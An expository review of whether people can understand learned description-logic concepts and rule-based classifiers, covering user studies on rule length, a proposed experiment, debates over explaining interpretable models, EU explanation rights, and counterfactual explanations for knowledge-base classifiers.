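Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, define one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. They distinguish this from *plausibility*, which is how likely a user is to accept the model as an explanation. The top concept, which accepts every case, is comprehensible in this sense because anyone can apply it without a mistake, but hardly anyone would find it plausible.

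### Why ratings cannot replace the other measures

An experiment by Siu and colleagues shows how poorly people judge their own understanding. They gave 62 adults rules for a robot team playing capture the flag. Of these adults, 49 had little or no familiarity with formal methods. For each rule, participants decided whether every plan that obeyed it would win. They could answer that the rule was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plans that obeyed it would lose.

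The average score was 45 percent. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 percent. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, with a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. People with more training in formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were also particularly prone to overconfidence.

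Ratings can also differ when performance does not. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that people rated longer rule sets as harder to use, although length had no significant effect on how often they answered correctly. The ratings mostly followed how long people took to answer. Participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Lage and colleagues point out that faster work there means a higher rate of pay, so slow questions may have seemed worse for that reason alone.

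Another problem with preferences is that people may prefer an explanation for reasons other than clarity. Ramaswamy (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations*, let people choose between explanations of an image classifier that used 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 visual features, such as "bed" or "stove". The most popular choice was 16, which 33 percent chose, although people recognised the features better when there were only 8. They had also seen how often each explanation agreed with the classifier, and some chose a longer one because it was more often correct.

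A rating is still worth collecting, since people may not bother to read a text that looks difficult. But a rating measures their impression of the text, and checking whether that impression is correct requires a task with right and wrong answers.

### Predicting what a system can answer: the PruneCEL study

The study most relevant to whether non-experts understand learned concepts is by Zhang and colleagues, who used such concepts to describe which questions a question-answering system answers correctly. Their learner, PruneCEL, searches from ⊤ downwards like CELOE, but works on knowledge bases with 73 to 156 million facts. Before extending a concept, it queries the database for the names and roles that would leave at least one example in the result, and generates only those extensions. Given the same ten minutes, CELOE and DRILL did not finish refining ⊤.

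This speed led to longer concepts. On seven learning problems, CELOE and DRILL returned concepts of one to three symbols, with F1 scores within 0.04 of ⊤'s. PruneCEL's concepts had 10 to 107 symbols and did better than ⊤ on every problem.

Zhang and colleagues then tested two of these concepts on people. Both describe the same system, MST5, on different benchmarks. One has 24 symbols, and the other has 20 according to the results table, though the printed formula has 22. Participants saw ChatGPT's English version instead of the formula. For each of 20 questions, they received at least five facts, enough for a reasoner to decide whether the question belonged to the concept, and had to say whether the system could answer the question.

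On 16 of the 20 questions, most of the 41 participants answered correctly. The 80 percent in the paper's abstract is therefore a share of questions, not of individual answers. On all but one question, the answers differed significantly from random guessing. With 41 answers, a significant difference requires a majority of about two thirds, so up to a third of the participants could have been wrong on a question that counts as a success.

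It also means that most readers agreed on the same wrong answer on at least three of the four failed questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the translation errors described in the previous section. Some of these readers may have understood the sentence but answered wrongly because it no longer matched the formula.

Three features of the design limit what follows for non-experts:

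- Zhang and colleagues distributed the survey to computer scientists, who are used to nested conditions.
- They used only questions on which the concept agreed with the system's real behaviour. On the full benchmarks, the two concepts had an F1 of only 0.56 and 0.57, so a reader who applied them perfectly would often be wrong about the system.
- The two concepts had similar lengths. PruneCEL's most accurate concept, with an F1 of 0.96, had 107 symbols, and no reader saw it.

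The study therefore supports only the claim that technically trained readers can usually apply a concept of 20 to 24 symbols if the translation is correct and someone has already picked out the relevant facts.

### Lists of names instead of formulas

Hitzler's research group has tested the output of ECII on larger groups of people without such training. But in *Towards human-compatible XAI*, Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2023) showed them a list of the concept names that occurred in the best solutions instead of formulas, to make the results easy for non-specialists to understand.

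Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, used the same format to compare ECII with people and with GPT-4. They took 45 pairs of image groups, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, with eight images in each group. Every explanation was a list of seven names. For the bakeries, the three lists were:

- ECII: Basket, Bread, Cake, Ceiling, Floor, Person, Wall
- People: Bake, Bakery, Bread, Indoor, Product, Store, Woman
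- GPT-4: Bakery Shop, Pastry Display, Bread Shelf, Indoor Scene, Cake Counter, Bread Basket, Food Showcase

Participants on Mechanical Turk saw two lists at a time and chose the one that better described what the first group of images had and the second did not. After excluding people who failed more than one attention check, Barua and colleagues analysed the answers of 265 participants:

| Comparison | Choices | Preference |
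|---|---|---|
| People against ECII | 3,282 to 693 | 83 percent for people |
| People against GPT-4 | 2,762 to 1,213 | 69 percent for people |
| GPT-4 against ECII | 2,514 to 1,461 | 63 percent for GPT-4 |

The averages hide large differences between image pairs. GPT-4's list beat the human one on 8 of the 45 pairs but lost to ECII's on 12. Participants preferred ECII's list by 79 to 11 for telling hotel rooms from cockpits. GPT-4 is also an old model now, so a newer model may compare differently with people.

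Barua and colleagues measured whether people considered GPT-4's or ECII's lists more accurate, but not whether people understood them. They nevertheless conclude that GPT-4's explanations are "more comprehensible to humans" than ECII's. Someone can prefer "Bakery Shop" to "Basket, Bread, Cake" without being able to predict how a classifier would treat a kitchen with a loaf on the table.

A list also leaves out the logic. It does not show whether an image needs all seven objects or only one. If a formula excludes an object, the list would still include its name, but without the "not". The experiments therefore provide some evidence about ECII's choice of vocabulary, but little about whether people can understand a description-logic concept.

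### Following a verbalised chain of reasoning

Other researchers have tested how well people follow proofs. Following a proof matters for understanding a single classification, because a reasoner often takes several steps to show that an individual belongs to a concept.

In the earliest experiments, Nguyen and colleagues tested single steps by translating individual inference rules into English arguments such as "Every A is a B. Every B is a C. Therefore every A is a C." People accepted some rules much more often than others. These results also helped predict how well people understood two-step arguments.

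*Testing the Adequacy of Automated Explanations of EL Subsumptions*, by Schiller, Schiller and Glimm, extends this to longer arguments, one of which shows in seven steps that a disease of the oesophagus is a disease of the digestive system. Their program can shorten an explanation by combining steps and omitting obvious ones. Each participant read eight explanations, half of them shortened, and judged whether each was logically correct. In two of the eight, the researchers had replaced one term with an unrelated one.

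The participants caught these errors in 13 of 14 cases. One also noticed a real fault that the researchers had overlooked, a template that presented a definition as a one-way statement. But there were only seven participants, all with experience in computer science. Schiller and colleagues included the errors to check that people were reading carefully, not to test their reasoning, and an unrelated term is much easier to spot than a wrong inference. Opinions were mixed on whether the texts should be shorter, and the group was too small to show whether shortening helped.

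Later work has not filled this gap. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports interviews in which ten people who often work with description logics were asked which of several proofs they found easier. In one comparison, half preferred the first proof, 30 percent the second, and 20 percent saw no difference. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) compares proofs by calculated measures, such as the number of axioms and a "bushiness" score, which is 1 for a straight chain and 6.2 for a full binary tree with five levels. One of its measures, the complexity of single steps, is based on earlier user studies. Such scores can be used to compare thousands of proofs, but researchers still have to establish which of them predict readers' mistakes.

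### What length does to readers of rules

The best evidence on the effect of length comes from simpler kinds of rules. Lage and colleagues wrote rule sets in which each line maps a combination of conditions to a recommendation. They invented aliens with unusual food preferences or illnesses so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether changing a fact would change it.

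The researchers varied the number of lines from 2 to 10, the number of items in each recommendation, the number of newly defined terms, and how often conditions were repeated. On average:

- Each extra line added about 1 second to the response time.
- Each extra item in a recommendation added about 2 seconds.
- Each new term added about 6 seconds.

The effects of lines and items were statistically significant in only one of the two settings, while the effect of new terms was significant in both. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but people made more mistakes when they had to decide whether a changed fact would alter the outcome than when they had to predict a recommendation.

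Naming a concept's repeated parts can shorten it, but may slow readers who don't already know the names. Lage and colleagues found that people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a term was defined once and then referred to by name than when its conditions were written out in full in every line.

Length may still affect comprehension. Lage and colleagues analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. This removed people who were not paying attention, but probably also those who found the rules hardest. The remaining participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so they could make up for longer rules by taking more time. The rules also had no roles, so nobody had to follow a chain such as "is married to someone who has a sibling who is a parent".

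Ramaswamy's experiment did find that people made more mistakes as explanations grew. Each of 125 participants looked at ten images. Those with a feature-based explanation marked which of its features were present:

| Features in the explanation | Seconds per image | Share of present features recognised | Correct predictions of the classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 | 72 percent | 65 percent |
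| 16 | 27.5 | 61 percent | 63 percent |
| 32 | 46.2 | 57 percent | 64 percent |

The last column stays level even though recognition gets worse. But the computer based these predictions on a score it calculated from the marked features, so people did not have to combine the features themselves. Combining the conditions is much of the work of applying a logical formula. A fourth group, which saw only example images, reached 60 percent in 11.6 seconds per image.

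Siu and colleagues tested rules of 17 to 49 symbols, the closest in length to learned concepts. Participants saw them as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Neither format nor length significantly affected accuracy, but most participants did so badly that longer rules could hardly have lowered it further. Participants also had to judge whether every possible plan would win, which is much harder than deciding whether one individual belongs to a concept.

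Comparisons between complete learning programs are harder to interpret. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 66 students used learned rules to predict credit card data. Rules from the new method, which favours small models, took less than half as long to use as rules from two older methods. But the methods also presented conditions differently, so length may not be the only reason for the difference. The researchers chose this data set because its models were the smallest.

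Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people, who compared the plausibility of learned rules in four domains. They found no general preference for short rules, and in two domains people slightly preferred longer ones. Extra conditions can make a rule seem better supported even if they don't make it more accurate. A part of a learned concept that is left over from the search, or that fits only one mislabelled example, may therefore make the concept more convincing to non-experts, who are least able to judge it.

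### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary the length of learned description-logic concepts and measure how well lay readers apply them. Each of the closest studies lacks at least one part of such a test:

| Study | Learned description-logic concepts | Mostly lay readers | Length varied | Readers apply the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes |
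| Barua and colleagues | only names | yes | no | no |
| Schiller and colleagues | no, proofs | no | yes | no |
| Lage and colleagues | no, handwritten rules | yes | yes | yes |
| Siu and colleagues | no, temporal logic | yes | yes | yes |

The experiment would not be difficult to run. It needs a prediction task and concepts of 5, 10, 20 and 40 symbols, each written both as a formula and as a sentence. Lengths of 5 and 10 are typical of CELOE and bounded fitting, 20 is typical of EvoLearner on difficult data, and 40 is well within the range of PruneCEL.

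**Materials.** The researchers would take several learned concepts of each length and replace their names with neutral ones, as Lage and colleagues did with their aliens. Otherwise, readers would recognise "uncle" and answer from memory. Consistent renaming changes neither the length nor the logic. The renamed concepts might look like this:

| Symbols | Formula | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Painter ⊓ ∃mentors.Singer | a painter who mentors at least one singer |
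| 10 | Painter ⊓ ((∃mentors.Singer) ⊔ (∃hires.¬Cook)) | a painter who either mentors at least one singer or hires at least one person who is not a cook |

Joining the ten-symbol concept with a nine-symbol description, such as Dancer ⊓ ((∃mentors.Cook) ⊔ (∃hires.Singer)), gives 20 symbols, and adding two more nine-symbol descriptions gives 40. Roles should be nested equally deeply at every length, so that the effect of length can be separated from the effect of nesting. Each sentence also has to pass the checks from the previous section. Otherwise a wrong answer could be due to a translation error, as it could in the PruneCEL study.

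Each test case would list a few facts: "Mara is a painter. She mentors Tom, who is a cook. She hires Lea, who is a singer." The reader would then decide whether the program accepts Mara. The five-symbol concept rejects her, and the ten-symbol concept accepts her because Lea is not a cook. The instructions have to state that anything not listed is false.

Half of the cases at each concept length should be members, so that accepting everyone (⊤) and rejecting everyone (⊥) both score 50 percent. The analysis should report members and non-members separately, because a reader given a long list of alternatives can accept someone after finding one that fits, but has to rule out every alternative before rejecting anyone. The alternative that fits should appear equally often at the beginning, middle and end of the list, since its position affects how much a reader has to check before accepting.

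Participants should have no training in logic. Each would see either formulas or sentences, with eight cases at each of the four lengths and the lengths in random order. The formula group first needs a short lesson on the symbols. Nobody should be excluded for failing the practice questions, because leaving out people who cannot learn the notation would overstate how well non-experts understand formulas. Separate attention checks, like those that Barua and colleagues used, can identify people who are not trying.

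The number of readers needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 · (z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores, d is the smallest difference worth detecting, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of a false alarm and of a missed effect. With σ at 20 percentage points, as in Siu and colleagues' experiment, and d at 10 points, the usual risks of 5 and 20 percent require 63 readers per group. Comparing the formats at all four lengths calls for a stricter threshold, which raises the number to 90. Scores based on only eight cases will vary more than Siu and colleagues' scores, which came from 30, so 120 per group would be safer.

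Longer learned concepts usually have different members from shorter ones, so some of their cases may be harder. A second comparison avoids this by using pairs of equivalent formulas. The decision-tree learner's concept of an aunt has 32 symbols, and its simplified version has the same members but only 13 symbols. If readers make more mistakes with the longer version on identical cases, the wording must be the cause.

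Researchers could first try the materials on a language model. *ConSim* (2025) uses models in place of people to test explanations on a large scale and cites evidence that the conclusions tend to agree with those of human studies, but it does not present models as a replacement for real participants. A current model would help find ambiguous sentences and wrong answer keys. It would probably also solve most of the 40-symbol cases, but that would reveal little about whether a person who has never seen the sign ∃ could solve them.

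The test should record response times, confidence and a clarity rating along with accuracy. If accuracy stays level while times rise, longer concepts take more effort to read but remain usable, as Lage and colleagues found for simpler rules. If accuracy falls towards 50 percent with formulas but not with sentences, putting concepts into sentences solves much of the problem. If it falls with both, rewording is not enough, and developers would have a reason to cap concept length.

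## Why a transparent classifier still needs explaining, and to whom

Suppose an experiment showed that ordinary readers can apply a 40-symbol concept correctly. Someone whom the program has rejected would still have to work out which of the 40 symbols led to the rejection. Sieger and colleagues argue that even a classifier anyone may read needs explaining, and their argument rests on three premises:

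1. People affected by a decision want to understand their own situation and check that the decision was fair.
2. A concept describes how the program treats every individual, so it often contains parts that are irrelevant to any one of them.
3. Learned concepts can be long and hard for non-experts to grasp, even in ordinary language.

If all three are true, access to the concept does not give these people what they need.

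### How well the premises hold

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and even Cynthia Rudin, a prominent critic of explaining opaque models, shares it. In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) write that individuals care less about the whole model, which they often cannot see, than about the information critical to the decision about them. This is a plausible assumption, not a survey result.

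Whether the second premise holds depends on how the formula joins its conditions. If it joins them with "or", an individual can belong to the concept by meeting one condition, and the others are irrelevant. If it joins them with "and", an individual must meet all of them. The logic ELH, for which Sieger and colleagues designed their method, has no "or". In their example, the concept of a mother is Female ⊓ ∃hasChild.⊤, and an individual must meet both conditions to be accepted. In ELH, the premise therefore applies mainly to rejections, because failing one condition is enough to be rejected.

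The third premise is plausible for the longest concepts but unproven for typical ones, since most learners produce concepts with far fewer than 20 symbols and nobody has measured how well lay readers apply learned concepts of different lengths. In Sieger and colleagues' own survey, 72 participants rated several short explanations but never the concept itself, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether the explanations helped more than the concept would have.

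However, the conclusion can hold without the third premise. If part of a concept is irrelevant to a reader, they still have to find the part that matters, even if they understand all of it.

### Five people and one definition

The definition of an uncle has only 11 symbols:

Male ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.Parent) ⊔ (∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent))

A condition is a *sufficient reason* for a decision about a person if it is true of that person and guarantees the same decision for anyone else who meets it. The table gives a sufficient reason for the decision about each of five people from the earlier examples. Ben and Dora have a sister, Anna, who is a parent. Carl is married to Dora, and Frank is married to Anna. Karl is single and has one childless brother.

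| Person | Uncle? | Sufficient reason | In words | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | yes | Male ⊓ ∃hasSibling.Parent | a man with a sibling who is a parent | 5 |
| Carl | yes | Male ⊓ ∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent | a man whose wife has a sibling who is a parent | 7 |
| Dora | no | ¬Male | not male | 2 |
| Karl | no | (¬∃hasSibling.Parent) ⊓ ¬∃married.⊤ | has no sibling who is a parent, and is not married | 9 |
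| Frank | no | (¬∃hasSibling.Parent) ⊓ ¬∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent | neither he nor his wife has a sibling who is a parent | 11 |

Dora gains the most from a separate explanation. If she read the whole definition, she would find that she meets the condition about siblings and might think the program had made a mistake. Frank's explanation has as many symbols as the definition. A man is an uncle if either alternative holds, so showing that he isn't one means ruling out both.

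This difference grows with the number of alternatives. If a concept has a separate description for each positive example, as SPaCEL's concept for Carcinogenesis may, a single matching description is enough to explain a yes. Explaining a no takes a failed condition from every description, unless one fact rules out many at once, as "not male" does for Dora.

It therefore matters which decision the concept describes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan if at least one of these conditions holds:

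- The credit history is too short and includes at least one bad past trade.
- There are at least four bad past trades.
- There is a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades.

Rudin points out that even if the list had hundreds of entries, the bank would only have to show a refused client one that applies. But if the model described the people who *get* a loan, a refused client would be in Frank's position. A developer who can choose should therefore learn a concept for the group most likely to ask for reasons.

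One entry may still not be enough for someone who wants to challenge a decision, because they need to know every alternative that applies. Suppose a client meets two of the conditions and the bank shows her only the first. If she proves that it rests on a wrong record, the bank will still refuse the loan because of the second.

### Irrelevant conditions in decision trees

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, argue more broadly against treating a readable model as its own explanation. They study decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of questions, and decision lists, in which the first rule that applies determines the result. The usual explanation of a tree's decision is the path through it, meaning all the questions asked and their answers. They compare this path with an *abductive explanation*, a set of features that guarantees the decision but would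 no longer do so if any feature were removed.

One of their trees predicts the outcome of tic-tac-toe positions. For the position they examine, the path tests five features. When they fix two of these and try all eight combinations of the other three, the prediction never changes, so those three conditions are irrelevant.

Even the smallest possible tree can contain irrelevant conditions, because it has to test conditions in some order. Suppose a tree for uncles first tests whether someone is male, then whether he has a sibling who is a parent, and finally whether his wife has one. Carl's path includes a "no" on the second test, which is irrelevant because he would still be an uncle if he had such a sibling. Testing the wife's siblings first would only move the problem to Ben's path.

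*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) found irrelevant conditions in trees learned by standard programs, including trees that could not be reduced. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proved that for some functions, every decision tree has paths with arbitrarily more irrelevant conditions than relevant ones.

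To measure the problem, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev used a program to remove as many conditions as possible from each explanation. On the data sets with the most redundancy, it removed on average about 60 percent of the conditions from paths in one commercial learner's trees, and about 50 percent from the explanations of a well-known list learner. They also found a path with 19 conditions, at least 10 of them irrelevant, in a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease.

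A reader can also explain a decision list's result wrongly by citing only the conditions of the rule that produced it. In one example, a rule returns 0 if the features x₂, x₄ and x₆ all equal 1. Those values do not guarantee the result, because if x₁ and x₃ also changed to 1, an earlier rule would apply and return 1. A correct explanation must also include x₃, but does not need x₂.

These results apply only partly to description-logic concepts. The uncle definition joins unordered alternatives with "or", so the reason for Carl's classification does not have to include his own siblings. Concepts from the tree-based learner TDL, however, do include conditions that a reason does not need. Its third description of an aunt has 15 symbols, but the five in Female ⊓ ∃hasSibling.Mother are enough to guarantee a positive classification.

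Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also set a very high standard. They call a model comprehensible only if a person can find, by hand, a reason that is correct and contains nothing unnecessary. A correct path with one superfluous condition fails this test, even if it is perfectly clear. They argue that the average person could not find such reasons, but they did not test this on anyone. They still see a good argument for using readable models such as trees and lists, because their programs computed minimal reasons for these in a fraction of a second.

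### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones instead. She mainly criticizes the common practice of explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, its explanations are wrong in the other 10 percent of cases, and nobody knows in advance which cases those are.

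Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about equally accurate on data from one Florida county. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximate model of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS might depend on race only through other factors that correlate with it.

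This objection does not apply to Ben's five-symbol reason, because that reason comes from the classifier itself and guarantees its decision. Rudin also writes that a completely faithful explanation would be pointless because it would equal the original model. That is true of an explanation of the whole model, but Ben's reason explains only one decision, and it is exact and less than half as long as the definition. Rudin's group has since developed explanations of single decisions too. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues count how many features have to change to typical values before a decision changes. If a bank refuses a loan only because the applicant has no credit history, the count is 1, however many features the model uses.

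A stronger reply to Sieger and colleagues is that a long concept may be badly learned. According to Rudin, programs that add and remove conditions one at a time might use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate. Rudin proposes minimising the share of errors plus a penalty λ for each condition. With λ at 0.01, a condition has to reduce the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. In EvoLearner's fitness formula, this would correspond roughly to a weight of 100 on accuracy instead of 2,048.

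The comparison between TDL and bounded fitting supports this reply, because bounded fitting's far shorter concepts did about as well or better. But a shorter model can still need explaining. No concept with fewer nodes than the uncle definition fits the family of six, yet the classifications of Dora and Frank still need different reasons.

Both sides want exact explanations and accept that someone affected by a decision needs only part of the model. They disagree about whether a person can find that part without help. Rudin writes that interpretable models "provide their own explanations", while Marques-Silva and Ignatiev want a program to compute them. Rudin is probably right about a concept with five symbols, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev are almost certainly right about one with a thousand. Only tests with readers can settle the question for the lengths in between.

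Some evidence suggests that people misread even simple models. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) cites a study in which users had to identify the most important feature in a decision tree. They tended to choose the feature at the top, which is not necessarily the most important. Sokol and Vogt conclude that transparency is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. They add that a model may be clear to its engineers and to experts in the field without being clear to anyone else.

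### Who needs the whole concept

A person affected by a decision wants to know why the program made it and whether it used the right facts about them. They can't check those facts from the concept alone, because it contains no facts about anyone. Errors in the records are common. If each of the 130 entries for COMPAS had a 1 percent chance of a typing error, nearly three quarters of all defendants would have at least one error in their data. An explanation for Karl should therefore say that the records list no wife, rather than that he is unmarried, so that he can correct them if they are incomplete.

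The developer wants to know where the classifier goes wrong and which part to change. This requires the whole concept, a list of misclassified examples, and an explanation of why each was misclassified. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, in which different algorithms differed by at most 1 percent in performance on the same data. Much larger gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated.

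A domain expert, such as a toxicologist, asks whether the concept agrees with what the field already knows. The expert also needs to see the whole concept, with names that make sense to a specialist. Someone shown only why one molecule was classified as it was might never see the odd condition that a negative test for chromosome damage indicates a carcinogen.

Experts also need to know what the classifier leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to consider it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know about the omission. They could see it in a readable model but not in an explanation of a single decision, because a factor missing from that explanation may still be somewhere in the model.

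A regulator has to check whether the classifier treats anyone unlawfully. The full concept shows whether the classifier uses a forbidden characteristic directly, as the uncle definition uses Male, but it may not reveal a condition that substitutes for one. For example, when the learner could not use Male or Female in the family of six, it used "not married" for the same purpose. To find such substitutes, the regulator also needs the classifier's decisions and has to compare how often it accepts members of different groups.

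The full concept is thus most useful to the developer and the domain expert, and least useful to the person it classifies.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least those that involve no human and have legal or similarly significant effects. The information must be concise, intelligible, and in clear and plain language.

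The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this insufficient, and a second court appointed an expert to determine what information she should receive. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, and the value the program had assigned to her for each factor.

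The Court of Justice ruled that an explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision", according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Just handing over the algorithm is not enough. In its summary of the case, Data Protection Hub writes that the right covers an explanation of the procedure and principles, not disclosure of the algorithm. The law firm CMS, in *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), advises businesses to explain the algorithm instead of disclosing it.

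The case concerned a credit score, so it is unclear how a court would treat a description-logic concept. A formula with ⊓ and ∃ is hardly plain language, and a thousand-word translation would not be concise. A short concept in ordinary language might be enough if the person also received the facts the program used. A company may also want to keep its concept secret, even if it is easy to read. Data Protection Hub's summary mentions closed proceedings for cases where trade secrets prevent disclosure.

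Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's guide, *EU AI Act Article 86*, people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation. The duty to provide it falls on the organisation that uses the system, not the one that built it. The industry federation Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

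It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. When the EU amended the Act in summer 2026, it kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI*. But it postponed the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as credit to 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The postponed rules are in Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the right already applies. A bank could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until the rules defining that category take effect. Until a court or an authority settles the point, someone refused credit by an automated system has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

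## Explaining one decision by what would have changed it

Someone rejected by a classifier may want to know what would have led to a different answer. A *counterfactual explanation* is a set of changes to the facts about a person that would have changed the classification. Sieger and colleagues took the idea from research on tabular data, where every person has the same list of features. A knowledge base has no such list, and a reasoner can derive facts that nobody entered, so the researchers first had to define what counts as a change.

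### Requests and candidates

The method starts with a request about an individual x and a concept C. An "add" request asks what would make x a member of C, and a "remove" request asks what would end x's membership. A *counterfactual candidate* is a new ABox A′ that grants the request while the TBox T stays the same:

- add: (T, A′) ⊨ C(x)
- remove: (T, A′) ⊭ C(x)

Most candidates are useless as explanations. An empty ABox, for instance, grants almost any "remove" request. Sieger and colleagues therefore set three conditions:

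- *Locality*: only facts about x may change.
- *Non-redundancy*: every change is necessary, so undoing any one of them would mean that the request is no longer granted.
- *Fewest changes*: no other candidate is closer to the original ABox.

Their example has one axiom, B ⊓ C ⊑ D, and three facts, B(x), C(x) and D(x). One could read it as a rule that anyone with a degree (B) and a licence (C) is eligible for a job (D). The request is to remove D(x). Deleting only D(x) achieves nothing, because the reasoner derives it again from the other two facts. Three candidates work:

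| Facts that remain | Facts removed | Changes | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| B(x) | C(x), D(x) | 2 | no |
| C(x) | B(x), D(x) | 2 | no |
| none | B(x), C(x), D(x) | 3 | yes |

The last candidate is redundant because B(x) could be restored without bringing D(x) back. The other two give the explanations "x would not be eligible without the licence" and "x would not be eligible without the degree".

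The formula for counting changes can miss some of them. It counts the concept and role names that occur in facts about x only before or only after the update. In the family of six, Ben has two sisters, Anna and Dora, and only Anna is a parent. Removing his link to Anna leaves him without a sibling who is a parent, but hasSibling still occurs in his facts because of Dora, so the distance is zero. Sieger and colleagues describe the distance in words as the number of added or removed axioms, which gives the more sensible answer of one.

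### Why removing is harder than adding

A membership can follow from the TBox in several ways, and a "remove" request has to block them all. The program works as follows:

1. Split the concept at its outermost "and". Making one part false is enough, so each part leads to its own candidates.
2. Search the TBox for everything that implies this part, and mark whatever is true of x for removal.
3. If the part follows from a combination such as B ⊓ C, choose one member of the combination to remove, and create a separate candidate for each choice.
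4. Repeat the search for whatever has been chosen, until the TBox offers no further route.
5. Delete the marked facts. For a part such as ∃hasChild.Male, delete x's links to all sons, but leave the facts about the sons alone.

If the example also had the axiom E ⊑ D and the fact E(x), every candidate would have to remove E(x) as well as B(x) or C(x). Sieger and colleagues prove that the program finds exactly the local candidates that have no redundant changes. It then keeps those with the fewest changes.

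An "add" request doesn't need this search because it requires only one sufficient set of facts. The program adds a fact for each part of the concept. This resembles *abduction*, the search for facts that, if true, would entail a given statement. ELH cannot express a contradiction, so new facts never conflict with old ones.

The main choice concerns links to other individuals. To make Emil a member of Male ⊓ ∃hasSibling.Parent, the program must give him a sibling who is a parent. The only parents in the family are his mother and father, and making either of them his sibling would be absurd, so the program adds a new person. As printed, however, it adds one for every ∃-condition, even if the individual x already meets it.

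### Writing out implied facts

Before the search, Sieger and colleagues add every implied fact to the ABox. Suppose all beagles are dogs, all dogs are mammals and all mammals are animals, and the original ABox contains only Beagle(x). Without this step, deleting Beagle(x) would be enough to remove Mammal(x), but x would also needlessly stop being an animal.

If the ABox lists all four facts from the start, the program removes Beagle(x), Dog(x) and Mammal(x) and keeps Animal(x). The count of three also reflects how much about x has to change. But the count now depends on how finely the TBox divides its categories. A knowledge base with names for five kinds of beagle would give the same change a higher count. Sieger and colleagues therefore treat this step as optional, since the best way to count may depend on the application.

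### Ranking by similarity to real non-members

Several candidates often tie for the fewest changes. For "remove" requests, the program then picks the one in which the altered x most resembles real individuals outside the concept. It compares features with the same distance measure, using either the distance to the nearest non-member or the average distance to all non-members.

Suppose the job example has three other people, none of them eligible. Two have only a degree and one has only a licence:

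| Candidate | Distances to the three people | Nearest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x loses the licence | 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| x loses the degree | 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

By the nearest non-member, the candidates tie. By the average, losing the licence ranks first. The reason is simple. Taking a feature away from x moves x one step further from every non-member who has it and one step closer to every non-member who lacks it. If a share p of the non-members has the feature, the average distance changes by

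p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

When each candidate removes one feature, the average therefore ranks removing the rarest feature first. Fewer of these three people have a licence than a degree, so the program cites the licence.

### What the survey found

Sieger and colleagues tested the ranking in a German online survey of 72 people aged 20 to 69, from technical and other professions. They recruited through social networks and asked participants to pass the survey on. The concepts came from ELTL, DL-Learner's program for EL, and described relatives or animal species. Participants read a classification by an imaginary AI and then several explanations of it, such as that the AI would not have called the animal a turtle if it had no scales. They rated how much each explanation helped them understand the decision, from 1 to 7.

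Each family concept had two explanations, one about gender and one about relatives, such as having a child, and each participant saw only one of the two. The explanations about relatives received higher ratings for all six concepts, and only those explanations scored significantly above the midpoint of 4. For the animals, participants saw the two to five explanations all together. They consistently found it helpful to read that an animal lays eggs, but otherwise showed no clear pattern.

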